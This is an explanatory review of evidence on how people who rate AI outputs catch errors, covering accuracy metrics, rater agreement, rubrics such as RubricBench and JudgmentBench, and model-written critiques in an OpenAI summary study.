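# Rubrics, critique assistance and adversarial roles for people who rate AI outputs: what the evidence shows

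## How do people rate AI outputs, and how is their error-catching measured?

Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, pay people to judge the models' output. A rater reads a request and one or more answers, then records how good the answers are or whether they are correct. Developers use these judgements to train models to produce answers like the ones raters approved of, and to test models, for instance by comparing a new version with an old one. In both cases, an error the rater misses is counted as good work.

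Raters miss many errors in AI outputs, and researchers have tried three remedies. A rubric is a written list of criteria, sometimes weighted, against which the rater scores an answer (if every item is a yes/no question, it is a checklist). A critique points out specific flaws in an answer, and a model prompted or trained to write critiques is a critic. An adversarial role is an assignment to make the system fail, to argue against an answer or to look only for its flaws. It is hard to tell how well these remedies work because the same set of judgements can show an improvement on one measure and a decline on another.

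### What raters do, and who they are

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual formats. The simplest is a score from 1 to 5 for a single answer. More commonly, the rater sees two answers to the same request and marks on a scale which is better and by how much. A five-point scale has a middle position for ties, but the eight-point scale in Anthropic's early work had none, so the rater had to choose. Developers discard most of this gradation before training by reducing the mark to "A beat B". A comparison of this kind doesn't record whether either answer is correct, and the rater still picks one when both are wrong.

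Other formats ask about errors directly. In 2022 DeepMind asked its raters whether an answer broke any of a list of rules, in effect an early rubric. One rule forbade offering financial advice. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, which discusses what such judgements stand for, treats this as asking raters to detect an objective matter. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers mark whether each of ten types of error was present in 900 outputs, while a different group gave the same outputs an overall score from 1 to 5. They then used a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it far less, so an output that contains a false statement can still get a respectable overall score.

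The people who rate AI outputs vary a lot, so results from one group may not carry over to another. For its early research, Anthropic hired American crowdworkers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and later Upwork. About 80% of them were 45 or younger and more than 70% held a degree, according to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers collect such data. Anthropic now uses data work platforms, which recruit and manage the raters. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study of code review, used more specialised contractors, who reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around fifty minutes on each review.

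### From a judgement to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, means training a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, or that a model of their ratings scores highly. Lambert describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect human preferences and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. Finally, they score the language model's answers with the reward model and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

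The Bradley–Terry model is usually used to link raters' choices to scores, and *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives it as the standard way to represent pairwise comparisons. If the reward model assigns scores r₁ and r₂ to two answers, the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The reward model is fitted by adjusting its scores until these probabilities match the raters' choices. It then replaces the raters in scoring a large number of answers that no person reads.

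A rater may prefer a confident answer with an invented date to a hesitant answer with the right one. One such mistake will probably have little effect among thousands of other comparisons. But if many raters prefer confident answers, the reward model will score confidence higher, and training will produce more of it whether or not the dates are right. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with length. Tired raters may fall back on the rule that longer is better, the reward model picks up the correlation, and training then exploits it.

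Developers no longer rely on RLHF alone. They also train models on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and Lambert notes that models now supply part of the feedback that people used to give. Human ratings still matter where no program can check the answer, and researchers often treat them as the correct answers when grading automatic judges.

### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

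Suppose a rater judges 200 answers, and the experimenter knows which 40 are wrong. Working alone, the rater catches 12 of the wrong answers and mistakenly flags 8 of the 160 correct ones. With an aid, meaning anything given to a rater to improve their judgement, the rater catches 20 and mistakenly flags 24.

| | Unaided | Aided |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught (of 40) | 12 | 20 |
| Sound answers flagged (of 160) | 8 | 24 |
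| Detection rate | 30% | 50% |
| False acceptance rate | 70% | 50% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 15% |
| Precision | 60% | 45% |
| Accuracy | 82% | 78% |

The detection rate is the share of wrong answers that the rater catches, and the false acceptance rate is the share that the rater accepts as right, so the two always add up to 100%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound answers that the rater flags. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, which is 12 of 20 without the aid and 20 of 44 with it. Accuracy is the share of all 200 judgements that are right. Some papers use "false positive rate" for false acceptances and others use it for false alarms, depending on whether they treat a sound answer or a flaw as the "positive" case. Some studies compute the detection rate over individual errors rather than answers, and one answer may contain several errors.

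With the aid, the rater catches eight more errors but raises sixteen more false alarms, and so makes fewer correct judgements. This doesn't show that the aid failed, because accuracy is a poor guide when most answers are sound. Someone who approved all 200 answers without reading them would score 80%, higher than the aided rater, but would catch no errors.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, a position paper written mostly at Meta, support this complaint with a safety-testing case in which about 8% of answers broke the rules. One judge caught 76% of the violations and the other 57%. The judge that caught fewer had the higher plain accuracy, 90% against 85%, because it raised fewer false alarms on the acceptable answers, which were the large majority. They recommend balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of sound answers correctly passed.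 In the 200-answer example, balanced accuracy rises from 62.5% to 67.5% with the aid, while plain accuracy falls.

Their argument rests on what happens when developers use a rater to compare models. If a model's true error rate is x, the rater will report a rate of

detection rate × x + false alarm rate × (1 − x).

The reported difference between two models' error rates is therefore the true difference multiplied by Youden's J, which is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. J is 0.25 for the unaided rater and 0.35 for the aided rater, so a true gap of ten percentage points would appear as 2.5 points with the unaided rater and 3.5 with the aided one. Both figures greatly understate the true gap, but the aided rater's is easier to distinguish from noise.

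The aid's effect on overall accuracy also depends on the share of answers that are wrong. The aid raises the rater's accuracy by 20 percentage points on wrong answers and lowers it by 10 points on sound ones, so it raises overall accuracy only if more than a third of the answers are wrong. If the rater behaved identically in both settings, the aid would raise accuracy in an experiment where half the answers contain errors and lower it in a deployment where a tenth do.

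Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to catching errors and avoiding false alarms, which suits comparing models but not every purpose. A false alarm takes a few minutes to resolve if a second reader checks each flag, but it pushes the model away from a sound answer if developers train directly on the flags. Studies should therefore report detection and false alarm rates separately, even if they also give a summary measure.

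### Why agreement is not accuracy

All of these measures require someone to know which answers are wrong. Often nobody does, and researchers report how far raters agree with each other. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict and p_e is the share on which they would do so by chance, given how often each uses each verdict. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

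Two raters can agree perfectly and be wrong about every answer. Suppose they judge ten answers, of which five are confidently worded but contain a factual error and five are hesitant but correct. If both raters take confidence as a sign of knowledge, both will pass the five confident answers and flag the five hesitant ones. Their observed agreement, p_o, is then 1. Each passes half and flags half, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (1 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 1. A third rater who judged all ten answers correctly would have a kappa of −1 with either colleague, so a manager who removed raters for disagreeing with the others would remove the only accurate one.

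That is an extreme case, but developers do have to decide whether to select raters by agreement. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's early team chose not to, hoping that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would work as well as a smaller, filtered set. Using many raters cancels out individual mistakes but not a bias they all share.

Hosking and colleagues found evidence of such a bias. Their crowdworkers agreed fairly well with one another on factual errors (0.64 on a statistic related to kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement). In a second experiment, the researchers instructed models to vary how assertively they answered, then compared the crowdworkers' marks with their own careful annotation of 300 examples for each error type. The crowdworkers marked fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap grew when the answers were assertive. The researchers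 concede that their own labels are not strictly unbiased, but a gap that changes with tone is hard to explain by carelessness alone.

Summarisation benchmarks commonly use one human label per summary as the answer key. A summary is "faithful" only if the source document supports every sentence in it, but Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that raters go by their general impression. They had five language models check each sentence separately, then selected summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five models objected to some sentence. These made up between 2% and 40% of the faithful-labelled summaries, depending on the benchmark. A person rechecked a sample of 78 of the disputed sentences and found that 61 were unsupported. Because the sample contained only suspicious cases, it cannot give the overall rate of missed errors, but it does show that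 an automatic judge can gain agreement with human labels by accepting the same unsupported sentences.

### Planted and natural errors

Experimenters can get a trustworthy answer key by planting errors, which means inserting flaws on purpose so that they know what there is to find. Natural errors are those that the author of the work, human or model, made without being asked to.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, an OpenAI study of summaries, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) found that raters who saw model-written critiques reported more flaws than raters who did not. The critiques might have been useful, or raters might have been accepting bad criticism of good summaries, and a count of reported flaws cannot distinguish the two. So the researchers had people write deliberately misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden in each, then checked whether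 other raters found that flaw. McAleese and colleagues likewise paid contractors to insert bugs into model-written code, and found that people comparing critiques agreed with one another more when they had a description of a known bug.

Planted errors may not resemble the ones models make. McAleese and colleagues also used a set of natural bugs, and found that the inserted bugs were on average more severe and harder for people to spot. Testing on inserted bugs could therefore understate how well raters would do in ordinary work. It could also overstate how well the critic would do, since most of its training had been on inserted bugs. If every answer in a test contains a planted flaw, there are no sound answers on which to measure a false alarm rate. The planted flaw is also rarely the only one in an answer, so a rater who points out another real defect may get no credit for it, or may even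 be marked as raising a false alarm.

Natural errors are the right material for testing raters, but nobody has a complete list of them. An earlier rater had already caught the natural bugs used in the OpenAI study, which tends to make them easy. If a set of outputs contains 100 real errors, earlier reviewers might find 60 of them. A new rater might then catch 45 of those 60 and 5 of the other 40. The study would report a detection rate of 75%, but the true rate would be 50%. The calculation leaves out the errors that everyone misses, which are the ones raters most need help catching.

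In the same study, the team also ran a critic over ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless". Where the critic claimed to find a problem, they asked people to review the answer again with the critique. In 24% of those cases, the reviewers agreed that the critique had found something that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second rater lowered the rating of "flawless" answers that much only 6% of the time. This suggests that many natural errors had slipped through. But this result has a similar difficulty, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and the reviewers had just read an argument that the problems existed.

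### Three outcomes that can come apart

Developers ultimately want to know whether an aid leads to better models, and even a clean gain in detection doesn't show that. Evidence that raters find more flaws is only weak evidence that they rate more accurately, which in turn is only weak evidence that their ratings will train a better model.

A rater can find more flaws without rating any better. The additional flaws may be trivial, false, or present in both answers being compared, in which case the choice between them stays the same. Saunders and colleagues encountered this problem before they settled on counting flaws. They first gave raters critiques to use while comparing answers, and treated the combined verdict of five unaided people as the truth. Human-written critiques produced a statistically significant improvement, while model-written critiques produced a small one that was within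 the noise. The team dropped the design because it needed so much labelling. The test may have understated the benefit of critiques, since an aided rater who noticed something that all five unaided people had missed would have counted as mistaken.

More accurate ratings also don't guarantee a better model. Scattered mistakes partly cancel out when a reward model is trained on enough comparisons, but the model learns to reproduce consistent ones. An aid could therefore raise accuracy from 78% to 82% and still do harm if the remaining errors all favor the same kind of output. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones. They also did not know what balance between missed bugs and invented ones would be best for training. Testing this would have required a separate round of data collection and training for each setting, which they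 judged too expensive, so they assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model.

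## Do rubrics make raters more accurate or only more consistent?

A rubric gives every rater the same list of things to look for, so their ratings will probably become more alike. They may not become more accurate, because the raters could all be looking for the wrong things. To test accuracy, a study has to compare raters with and without the rubric on answers whose quality was established independently, and few studies of human raters do this.

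### What the rater does with each kind of rubric

The word "rubric" covers several different tools. The simplest is a general scale that fits any answer of a given type. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), a Google study of machine translation, used one. Raters gave each passage a number from 0 to 6, where 6 meant perfect meaning and grammar, 4 meant that most of the meaning survived with a few grammar mistakes, and 0 meant nonsense. These numbers were averaged to score the whole translation system. The scale doesn't specify how much a slight inaccuracy should lower the score compared with an awkward phrase, so each rater decides individually.

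A fixed list of rules splits a judgement into parts. The DeepMind rules mentioned earlier were written for Sparrow, a dialogue system that answered factual questions. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes the 23 rules, which include bans on threats and on claiming to have feelings. The team kept each rule short enough to understand on its own. A rater saw one rule, held a conversation with Sparrow and marked whether Sparrow had broken that rule. The team trained one reward model to predict whether a rater would judge a given rule broken, and others on raters' overall preferences. It used both kinds of prediction to adjust Sparrow and did not add the marks up into a score for each conversation.

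Other rubrics apply to a single request. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, worked with legal rubrics of this sort, in which an expert lists what a good answer to one particular task should contain. The rater goes through the list and awards points for each item, or subtracts them for faults such as invented facts. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, give a standard way to turn the items into a total:

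score = (points earned − penalties) / (all points available),

cut off at 0 and 1. If the items are worth 10 points and an answer earns 8 but incurs a penalty of 3, it scores (8 − 3) / 10 = 0.5. Items need not be yes/no questions. Some rubrics use graded levels, and each level then earns a set fraction of the item's weight.

A rater using an error taxonomy starts from the answer's flaws. Freitag and colleagues adapted a translation framework, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which the rater highlights each error in the text, assigns it a category such as accuracy or style, and grades its severity. A major error adds 5 points and a minor one adds 1, except that minor punctuation errors add 0.1. Lower scores are better. A passage with one serious mistranslation, one awkward phrase and one misplaced quotation mark scores 5 + 1 + 0.1 = 6.1, and a passage too garbled to analyse scores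 25. Raters can record errors that nobody predicted, which a checklist often doesn't allow.

### Good and bad rubrics in RubricBench

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effect of a rubric on people. Two people with experience of evaluating language models picked the better answer in each of 100 pairs, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time. They chose correctly 92.0% of the time with rubrics written by people and 61.0% of the time with rubrics written by Google's Gemini model. When Gemini itself did the judging, its accuracy was 83.0% with the human-written rubrics and 54.0% with the model-written ones.

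A gap of 31 percentage points on 100 pairs is too large to be noise. Its meaning depends on how the researchers decided which answer was correct and how they wrote the rubrics.

The pairs came from public benchmarks, which already recorded which answer people preferred. Zhang and colleagues kept cases that are hard to judge by appearance, such as those where the worse answer was at least one and a half times as long as the better one, or had neater formatting or a more confident tone. Two annotators then independently wrote yes/no items for each request without seeing either answer. A senior reviewer merged their lists, keeping the items both annotators agreed on and dropping subjective ones. Most of the finished rubrics had four to six items.

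The annotators wrote the rubrics without seeing the answers, so they could not tailor items to the winning answer. Some circularity remains, because "correct" here means "matches the preference in the source benchmark". If the annotators and the people who recorded those preferences share an idea of what makes a good answer, a rater who follows the rubric will be scored as correct whether or not that idea is sound.

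One request in the set shows how this could happen. A user asks how much 120,000 in savings will be worth after 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human-written rubric requires the answer to point out that the rate is missing and ask for it, so an answer that assumed 3% and calculated the total lost. Many people would agree with that verdict, but someone who finds a clearly stated assumption more helpful would not, and the rubric's writer decided the question before the rater began. The 92% shows that people can use a well-made rubric to recover other people's preferences, but it is weaker evidence that they catch more errors.

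The human study also had no arm without a rubric. If the two annotators would have scored 75% unaided, the human-written rubrics helped them and the model-written ones did harm. If they would have scored 55%, both kinds helped. They might even have scored 90% unaided, in which case the good rubrics added almost nothing. The study did include a rubric-free condition for model judges, on the benchmark as a whole:

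| Judge | No rubric | Model-written rubric | Human-written rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, 100 pairs | — | 61.0% | 92.0% |
| Gemini, same 100 pairs | — | 54.0% | 83.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |

Scores in the "No rubric" column probably fall below 50% because the pairs chosen were ones in which the worse answer looks better. Human-written rubrics raised these judges' accuracy by 29 to 46 points, while model-written ones raised it by anywhere from almost nothing to 19 points. It would be risky to assume that people would gain as much, because the answer key consists of human preferences that the source benchmarks recorded before these rubrics existed. Unaided people may well start with much higher accuracy than unaided models.

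The model-written rubrics did poorly mainly because they left out what the human authors considered essential. Zhang and colleagues compared five methods of generating rubrics, and the best recovered 54% of the human items. One of the five, TICK (Cook et al., 2024), has a model write a yes/no checklist for each request. Its checklists averaged about six items and recovered only 26% of the human ones, and 74% of its items matched nothing in the human rubric. Unmatched items may still be good, since the human authors deliberately kept their lists short. With TICK's checklists, DeepSeek-v3.2 still scored 50.4%, about 12 points more than with no rubric.

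A bad rubric can be hard to recognise by reading it. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) asked experts whether automatically generated rubrics were acceptable, and they rated every one acceptable or mainly acceptable. This doesn't contradict RubricBench's results, which come from a different domain and a different method of generating rubrics. But experts who read a rubric mostly check that its items are sensible, and in RubricBench the serious defect was often a missing item.

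### Why high agreement doesn't show that a rubric works

Many papers defend their rubrics by reporting how often raters agree. For *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 2,458 cases in which a model had written a long research report or carried out a programming task. Two groups of people independently marked whether each output satisfied a particular rubric item. The two groups agreed on 90.4% of the cases, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.808.

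This high figure shows that people can apply these items reliably, but not that the rubric caused the agreement, because both groups used the same rubric and guidelines. The team had also removed about 6% of the original items as ambiguous or impossible to verify, hired the annotation teams that scored highest on a pilot test, and trained them further. Any of these steps could have raised agreement. There is also no obvious figure to compare it with, because raters without the rubric would never face a question such as "does the report cite its sources in the required format?" They would have to judge whether the report was any good, which is harder and on which people would surely agree less.

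Smaller studies have the same limit. In Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, three experts used a fixed rubric to assess AI-written social science and reached an average kappa of 0.67. No second group assessed the same work without the rubric, so we can't tell whether the rubric raised or lowered that figure.

Some evidence from models acting as judges suggests that a clearer rubric can increase consistency without increasing accuracy. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested a way to clarify the wording of rubrics without human labels, and found that the clearer rubrics made model judges agree more with each other but not with people. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), having a model expand and rephrase the criteria was meant to add clarity, but it lowered the match between model and human verdicts by 15–20%. Adding concrete examples to human-written criteria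 improved the match. A plausible explanation is that rewording can change a criterion's meaning, and judges then agree on the changed version.

Agreement can still be a useful guide to rubric quality. *Agreement Without Alignment* also describes a method by Chen and colleagues that discards the items on which model judges disagree most. On the lawyers' ratings from JudgmentBench, this brought the judges closer to the human verdicts. Items that nobody can apply consistently add noise, so removing them can help. But the items that remain may be the easy ones. When Rao and Callison-Burch had two models score research reports against 931 criteria, the models disagreed on about 28% of the criteria that called for critical analysis and on 14–15% of those about listing or depth. Keeping only the criteria with high agreement would therefore remove more of the ones about analysis.

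### Comparisons between rating methods

The translation study by Freitag and colleagues comes closer to a controlled test, because it separates the effects of rating method and rater skill. For each of two language pairs, the researchers took ten translations of the same news texts, most by machines and some by people. Crowdworkers scored them on the 0–6 scale, as did professional translators, and a different group of professionals marked errors. Freitag and colleagues also had the official ratings from a yearly translation competition, which came from crowdworkers for Chinese to English and from a mix of researchers and translators for English to German.

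The competition raters ranked one of the three human translations into German last of ten translations. It was a deliberately free paraphrase, and raters without professional training seem to prefer literal wording. Professionals who marked errors ranked it third, behind the other two human translations and ahead of every machine translation. For Chinese to English, the competition raters scored only one of the two human translations and ranked it last of nine. The professionals ranked both human translations above all the machine translations.

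Error marking looks like a great improvement until one looks at the professionals who used the simple scale. They also put every human translation ahead of every machine, and their ranking of the systems was nearly the same. Most of the improvement over the crowd therefore seems to come from professional skill rather than from the taxonomy. (The match between the two professional rankings is a little flattering, because the researchers chose the severity weights partly for producing it.)

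Marking errors made the professionals more consistent. Their average pairwise agreement was 0.58 for English to German, compared with 0.30 for professionals using the scale, and 0.41 compared with 0.17 for Chinese to English. Marking errors also cost about three times as much. It is harder to say whether it made them more accurate. The two methods often gave different results on individual passages, with a correlation of only about 0.5. Freitag and colleagues treat error marking as the "platinum standard" against which they measure everything else, so their study cannot show that error marking is right when the two methods disagree.

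Rubrics did badly in JudgmentBench, which checks ratings against an independent standard. Yang and colleagues had a model produce legal work at three levels of quality by telling it to be more or less thorough, precise, clear and so on. They then recruited 51 practising lawyers, who alternated over 30 tasks between scoring three answers with an expert-written rubric and choosing the better answer in each pair. The study tested which method recovered the intended order of quality.

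When lawyers compared two answers directly, they chose the one intended to be better 66.9% of the time. When a lawyer scored both with the rubric, the intended better answer scored higher only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. The difference looks far larger when judgements are pooled. Each task had about 17 direct judgements of each pair, enough for most individual mistakes to cancel out, and the resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). The average correlation for the rubric scores was 0.150. Direct comparison was also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes per judgement, against 4.7 minutes with the rubric.

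The rubrics failed largely because answers of different quality earned the same points on about three-quarters of the item-by-item comparisons. For example, a thorough memo and a superficial one can both satisfy an item such as "identify the governing clause". Removing the penalties from the totals made little difference.

The study doesn't establish that rubrics make lawyers worse judges, because the lawyers who worked without a rubric also had a different task. They compared answers directly, and people generally find it easier to say which of two things is better than to put a number on one. A fairer test would give the rubric to half of the lawyers making comparisons. Yang and colleagues also concede that the rubrics may be a poor fit for the qualities they manipulated. They planted no errors, so the result concerns general quality rather than error-catching.

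Length is a further problem because the better answers were usually longer. The researchers collected another 300 comparisons, in which they regenerated the weaker answer to reverse which of the two was longer. They estimated that about 66% of the direct method's advantage over chance was associated with length. Removing that share of the advantage would lower the direct method's win rate from 66.9% to about 56%, close to the rubric's 54.2%. The comparison is rough, since length may also have influenced the rubric scores, and a more thorough legal analysis is often longer for good reason. But the rubric's main effect could still have been to stop lawyers from rewarding length, which would count in its favour in other settings.

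Glaese and colleagues give two reasons for asking Sparrow's raters about specific rules instead of harm in general. Raters directed to one rule at a time supply examples of the failures the team wants to study, and a reward model that takes the rule as an input learns more efficiently. Both help the developer, but neither means that raters are more likely to judge a given conversation correctly. The researchers report that raters still disagreed about whether Sparrow had broken a rule, sometimes because the rule was ambiguous and sometimes because the rater lacked the knowledge to decide.

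### How a wrong answer earns a high score

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much paracetamol to give a child who weighs 20 kg, at the usual 15 mg per kilogram. The right dose is 300 mg. One answer slips a decimal place and recommends 3,000 mg, surrounded by sensible advice. Another just says "300 mg". A rater scores both on six items of equal weight:

| Item | "3,000 mg", with advice | "300 mg" |
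|---|---|---|
| States a dose in milligrams | yes | yes |
| Explains that the dose depends on weight | yes | no |
| Gives the minimum time between doses | yes | no |
| Gives the maximum number of doses a day | yes | no |
| Tells the parent to check the strength on the bottle | yes | no |
| Gives the right dose | no | yes |
| Score | 83% | 33% |

The dangerous answer scores much higher. Giving the last item more weight helps, but the right answer scores higher only if that weight exceeds 4. With a weight of 5, the dangerous answer scores 50% and the right answer 60%. It is safer to fail any answer that fails the last item, whatever its other scores. This works only if the rubric's author knows the right dose and foresees that an answer might get it wrong.

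If the wrong answer also suggests adding aspirin, which doctors avoid giving to children, its score stays at 83% because no rubric item covers aspirin. A rater using an error taxonomy could mark the suggestion as a major error, but only if they recognised it as one.

RubricBench contains cases where answers earned points without substance. One user asked for a program that would convert every possible database query from one language to another, which isn't feasible. The human-written rubric required the answer to admit this and define a workable subset. The model-written rubric had items about particular programming tools and assumed that the task was possible. Under the model-written rubric, an answer that falsely claimed to handle every case passed, and an honest answer that covered only some cases failed. In another case, the rubric was sound but the model judge misapplied it. The request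 needed a real professional quarterback, and neither answer named one. The judge noted this and then chose the answer that met four of the five items, as though the missing requirement were minor.

Raters can also let a general impression decide individual items, which education researchers call a halo effect. Peng and colleagues describe a similar error by a model judge. A coding assistant had hidden instructions never to reveal secret keys and never to mention that rule. When a user asked for a key, the assistant refused and cited the rule. The judge was asked whether the assistant had avoided disclosing its hidden instructions, and it wrongly answered yes because the assistant had kept the key secret.

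Having a separate item for an error also doesn't ensure that raters will notice it. The crowdworkers studied by Hosking and colleagues had an item for factual errors and still marked too few in assertive answers. In the paracetamol example, a rater who trusts the confidently stated arithmetic would also tick the last item and give the wrong answer a score of 100%.

### Criteria that change as raters read

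Rubric authors can't foresee every flaw, and they often discover what they care about only by reading answers. Teachers do this when they update a marking scheme after seeing students' mistakes. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this "criteria drift" and describes developers who kept revising their own criteria as they graded model outputs. The developers' grades were also inconsistent. The study doesn't establish whether their criteria would have settled with another hour or two of grading.

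Drift means that a rater may judge the first answers by a different standard from the last. The usual remedy, in classrooms as well, is to regrade the early answers, which adds work. Drift also means that two experts who write rubrics separately may produce different ones. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, three annotators wrote their own rubrics for the same ten assignments. The rubrics averaged 10.7 items, and any two differed in length by an average of 3.6 items. Fewer than half of the resulting pairs of scores fell within ten percentage points of each other.

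Zhang and colleagues had their annotators write rubric items without seeing the answers, so that they could not tailor the rubric to the winning answer. But annotators who work this way also can't include flaws that become obvious only on reading an answer. To address both problems, a researcher could write the rubric after reading one batch of answers and then test it on a new batch, with a control group that rates the new batch without the rubric. Even this rubric will go out of date, because a new model may make mistakes that the old one didn't.

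## Do model-written critiques help raters find flaws in prose?

Unlike a rubric written in advance, a critique can point out a flaw nobody foresaw, because the critic has read the answer. The main evidence that model-written critiques help people find flaws in prose still comes from the 2022 OpenAI study by Saunders and colleagues, which included the deliberately misleading summaries mentioned earlier. Later studies used longer and harder texts, but most of them gave raters a different kind of help.

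### The summary experiment

The task was to summarise one aspect of a text. One request was to summarise the setting of a short story about a quiet king called Steve. The answer described a medieval kingdom but left out that the story takes place inside the video game Minecraft. The one-sentence critique was that the answer should mention this.

Saunders and colleagues trained a model on thousands of critiques written by OpenAI's contractors. They also trained it to write summaries and to predict whether a person would find a critique valid and helpful.

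Each question in the experiment had three summaries. The model wrote one, and a contractor wrote an honest one and another with a flaw meant to be hard to spot. Six raters worked on each question. Each saw one summary, with or without critiques, and none had read the source text before. The researchers chose long texts, roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words, because they expected critiques to make more difference there.

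Raters listed every flaw they could find, graded the severity of each and rated the summary from 1 to 7. They had no time limit and read only as much of the text as they needed. Aided raters also saw up to eight critiques, sorted by predicted helpfulness. They could adopt a critique with one click and then edit it, but they edited only 15.3% of those they adopted.

### What the critiques added

Raters shown model-written critiques reported about 50% more flaws, with increases for all three kinds of summary. Some increase was likely even if the critiques were poor, because clicking a button takes less effort than writing a criticism. The misleading summaries give a better test because their flaws had been recorded. The people who wrote these summaries also judged whether each of the other reported flaws was valid.

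| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| **Misleading summaries** | | |
| Hidden flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Reported flaws judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid flaws per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Valid flaws new to the author, per summary | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| **Model-written summaries** | | |
| Summaries with at least one reported flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Mean mark out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

With critiques, raters' detection rate for hidden flaws rose by 18 percentage points, though they still missed more than half of them. The rates with and without critiques each have a standard error of about 5 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but its true size could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 32 points.

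The share of reported flaws that were valid barely changed, which suggests that raters did not accept whatever the model wrote. But because they reported more flaws overall, they also reported more invalid ones. The figures in the table imply a rise from about 0.23 invalid criticisms per summary to 0.39, or about one more invalid criticism for every two additional valid ones. This tradeoff is good if someone checks the criticisms before using them, but less good if they go straight into training.

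The results for model-written summaries are harder to interpret because nobody had a list of their flaws. The critiques probably revealed some real problems and also made raters pickier. Most of the additional flaws raters reported were minor, and most concerned missing information rather than false statements. Reports of major and critical flaws rose less, and reports of factual inaccuracies rose modestly. For a developer who wants truthful summaries, the increase in reported inaccuracies matters more than the overall 50% increase.

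One published sample shows how minor a helpful critique could be. A summary of a politician's views on human rights misspelled "principles" as "principals". All five of the model's critiques were about this word, and two proposed the wrong correction. A person marked the other three as helpful.

The critic had also learned from the same pool of contractors who served as raters. Saunders and colleagues describe the arrangement as using a model to make their raters more careful. Such a critic can help a tired or hurried rater without adding any knowledge the rater lacks. The task suited this kind of help, because a rater needed at most about ten minutes and could check every criticism against the source text. We can't tell from this result whether critiques would help on a question the rater could not have answered alone.

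### More critiques, and supporting quotations

Earlier in the project, the researchers had varied the number of critiques:

| Critiques shown | Flaws reported per summary | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 6.3 |
| Four | 1.06 | 5.8 |
| Eight | 1.31 | 6.3 |

The first four critiques added 0.32 flaws and the next four added 0.25, so raters were still reporting more flaws as the number of critiques rose to eight. The differences in time are small enough to be noise. In the main experiment, aided raters took slightly longer, but only because they wrote down more flaws, each of which took about a minute. The reported flaws were not checked for validity, so the counts don't show whether the last four critiques were as reliable as the first four.

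The team also retrained the model to support each critique with quotations, and clicking on a critique highlighted the relevant passages. Raters found no more flaws with the quotations than without them, but they saved a little under a minute. A simple text search, which highlighted the longest run of words that the critique shared with the text, saved almost as much time. Raters seem to have benefited from finding the right paragraph quickly.

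### Why the gain may not reach comparison data

In the pilot described earlier, Saunders and colleagues had raters compare two answers. Critiques helped the raters choose faster, but the gain in accuracy from model-written critiques could have been due to chance.

Even useful critiques might produce a gain of only that size. Suppose that a fifth of answers contain a serious flaw that an unaided rater misses, and that the answers are otherwise equally good. Exactly one answer will have such a flaw in 32% of pairs. The rater will choose the flawed answer in half of these, or 16% of all pairs. Now suppose that critiques reveal a quarter of the flaws the rater would have missed, which is roughly what happened with the misleading summaries. The rater then makes the wrong choice in 12% of pairs. Accuracy rises from 84% to 88%, which is much harder to detect than an increase in the number of reported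 flaws. An experiment would need about 1,200 comparisons in each group to have a good chance of detecting this rise in accuracy.

Critiques can also make comparisons worse. A rater who counts criticisms may reject an answer with three trivial faults in favour of one with a single serious error. A valid but petty critique counts as a success when the goal is to list flaws, but it distracts a rater who has to choose between answers.

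Critiques might help raters choose between two responses if they are written for that purpose. Under the annotation guidelines in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), a study in which people judged critiques and critiques of critiques, the critic reads two responses together and concentrates on errors that affect the final verdict, with minor issues optional. The critic in the OpenAI study, by contrast, had learned to find faults in one summary at a time.

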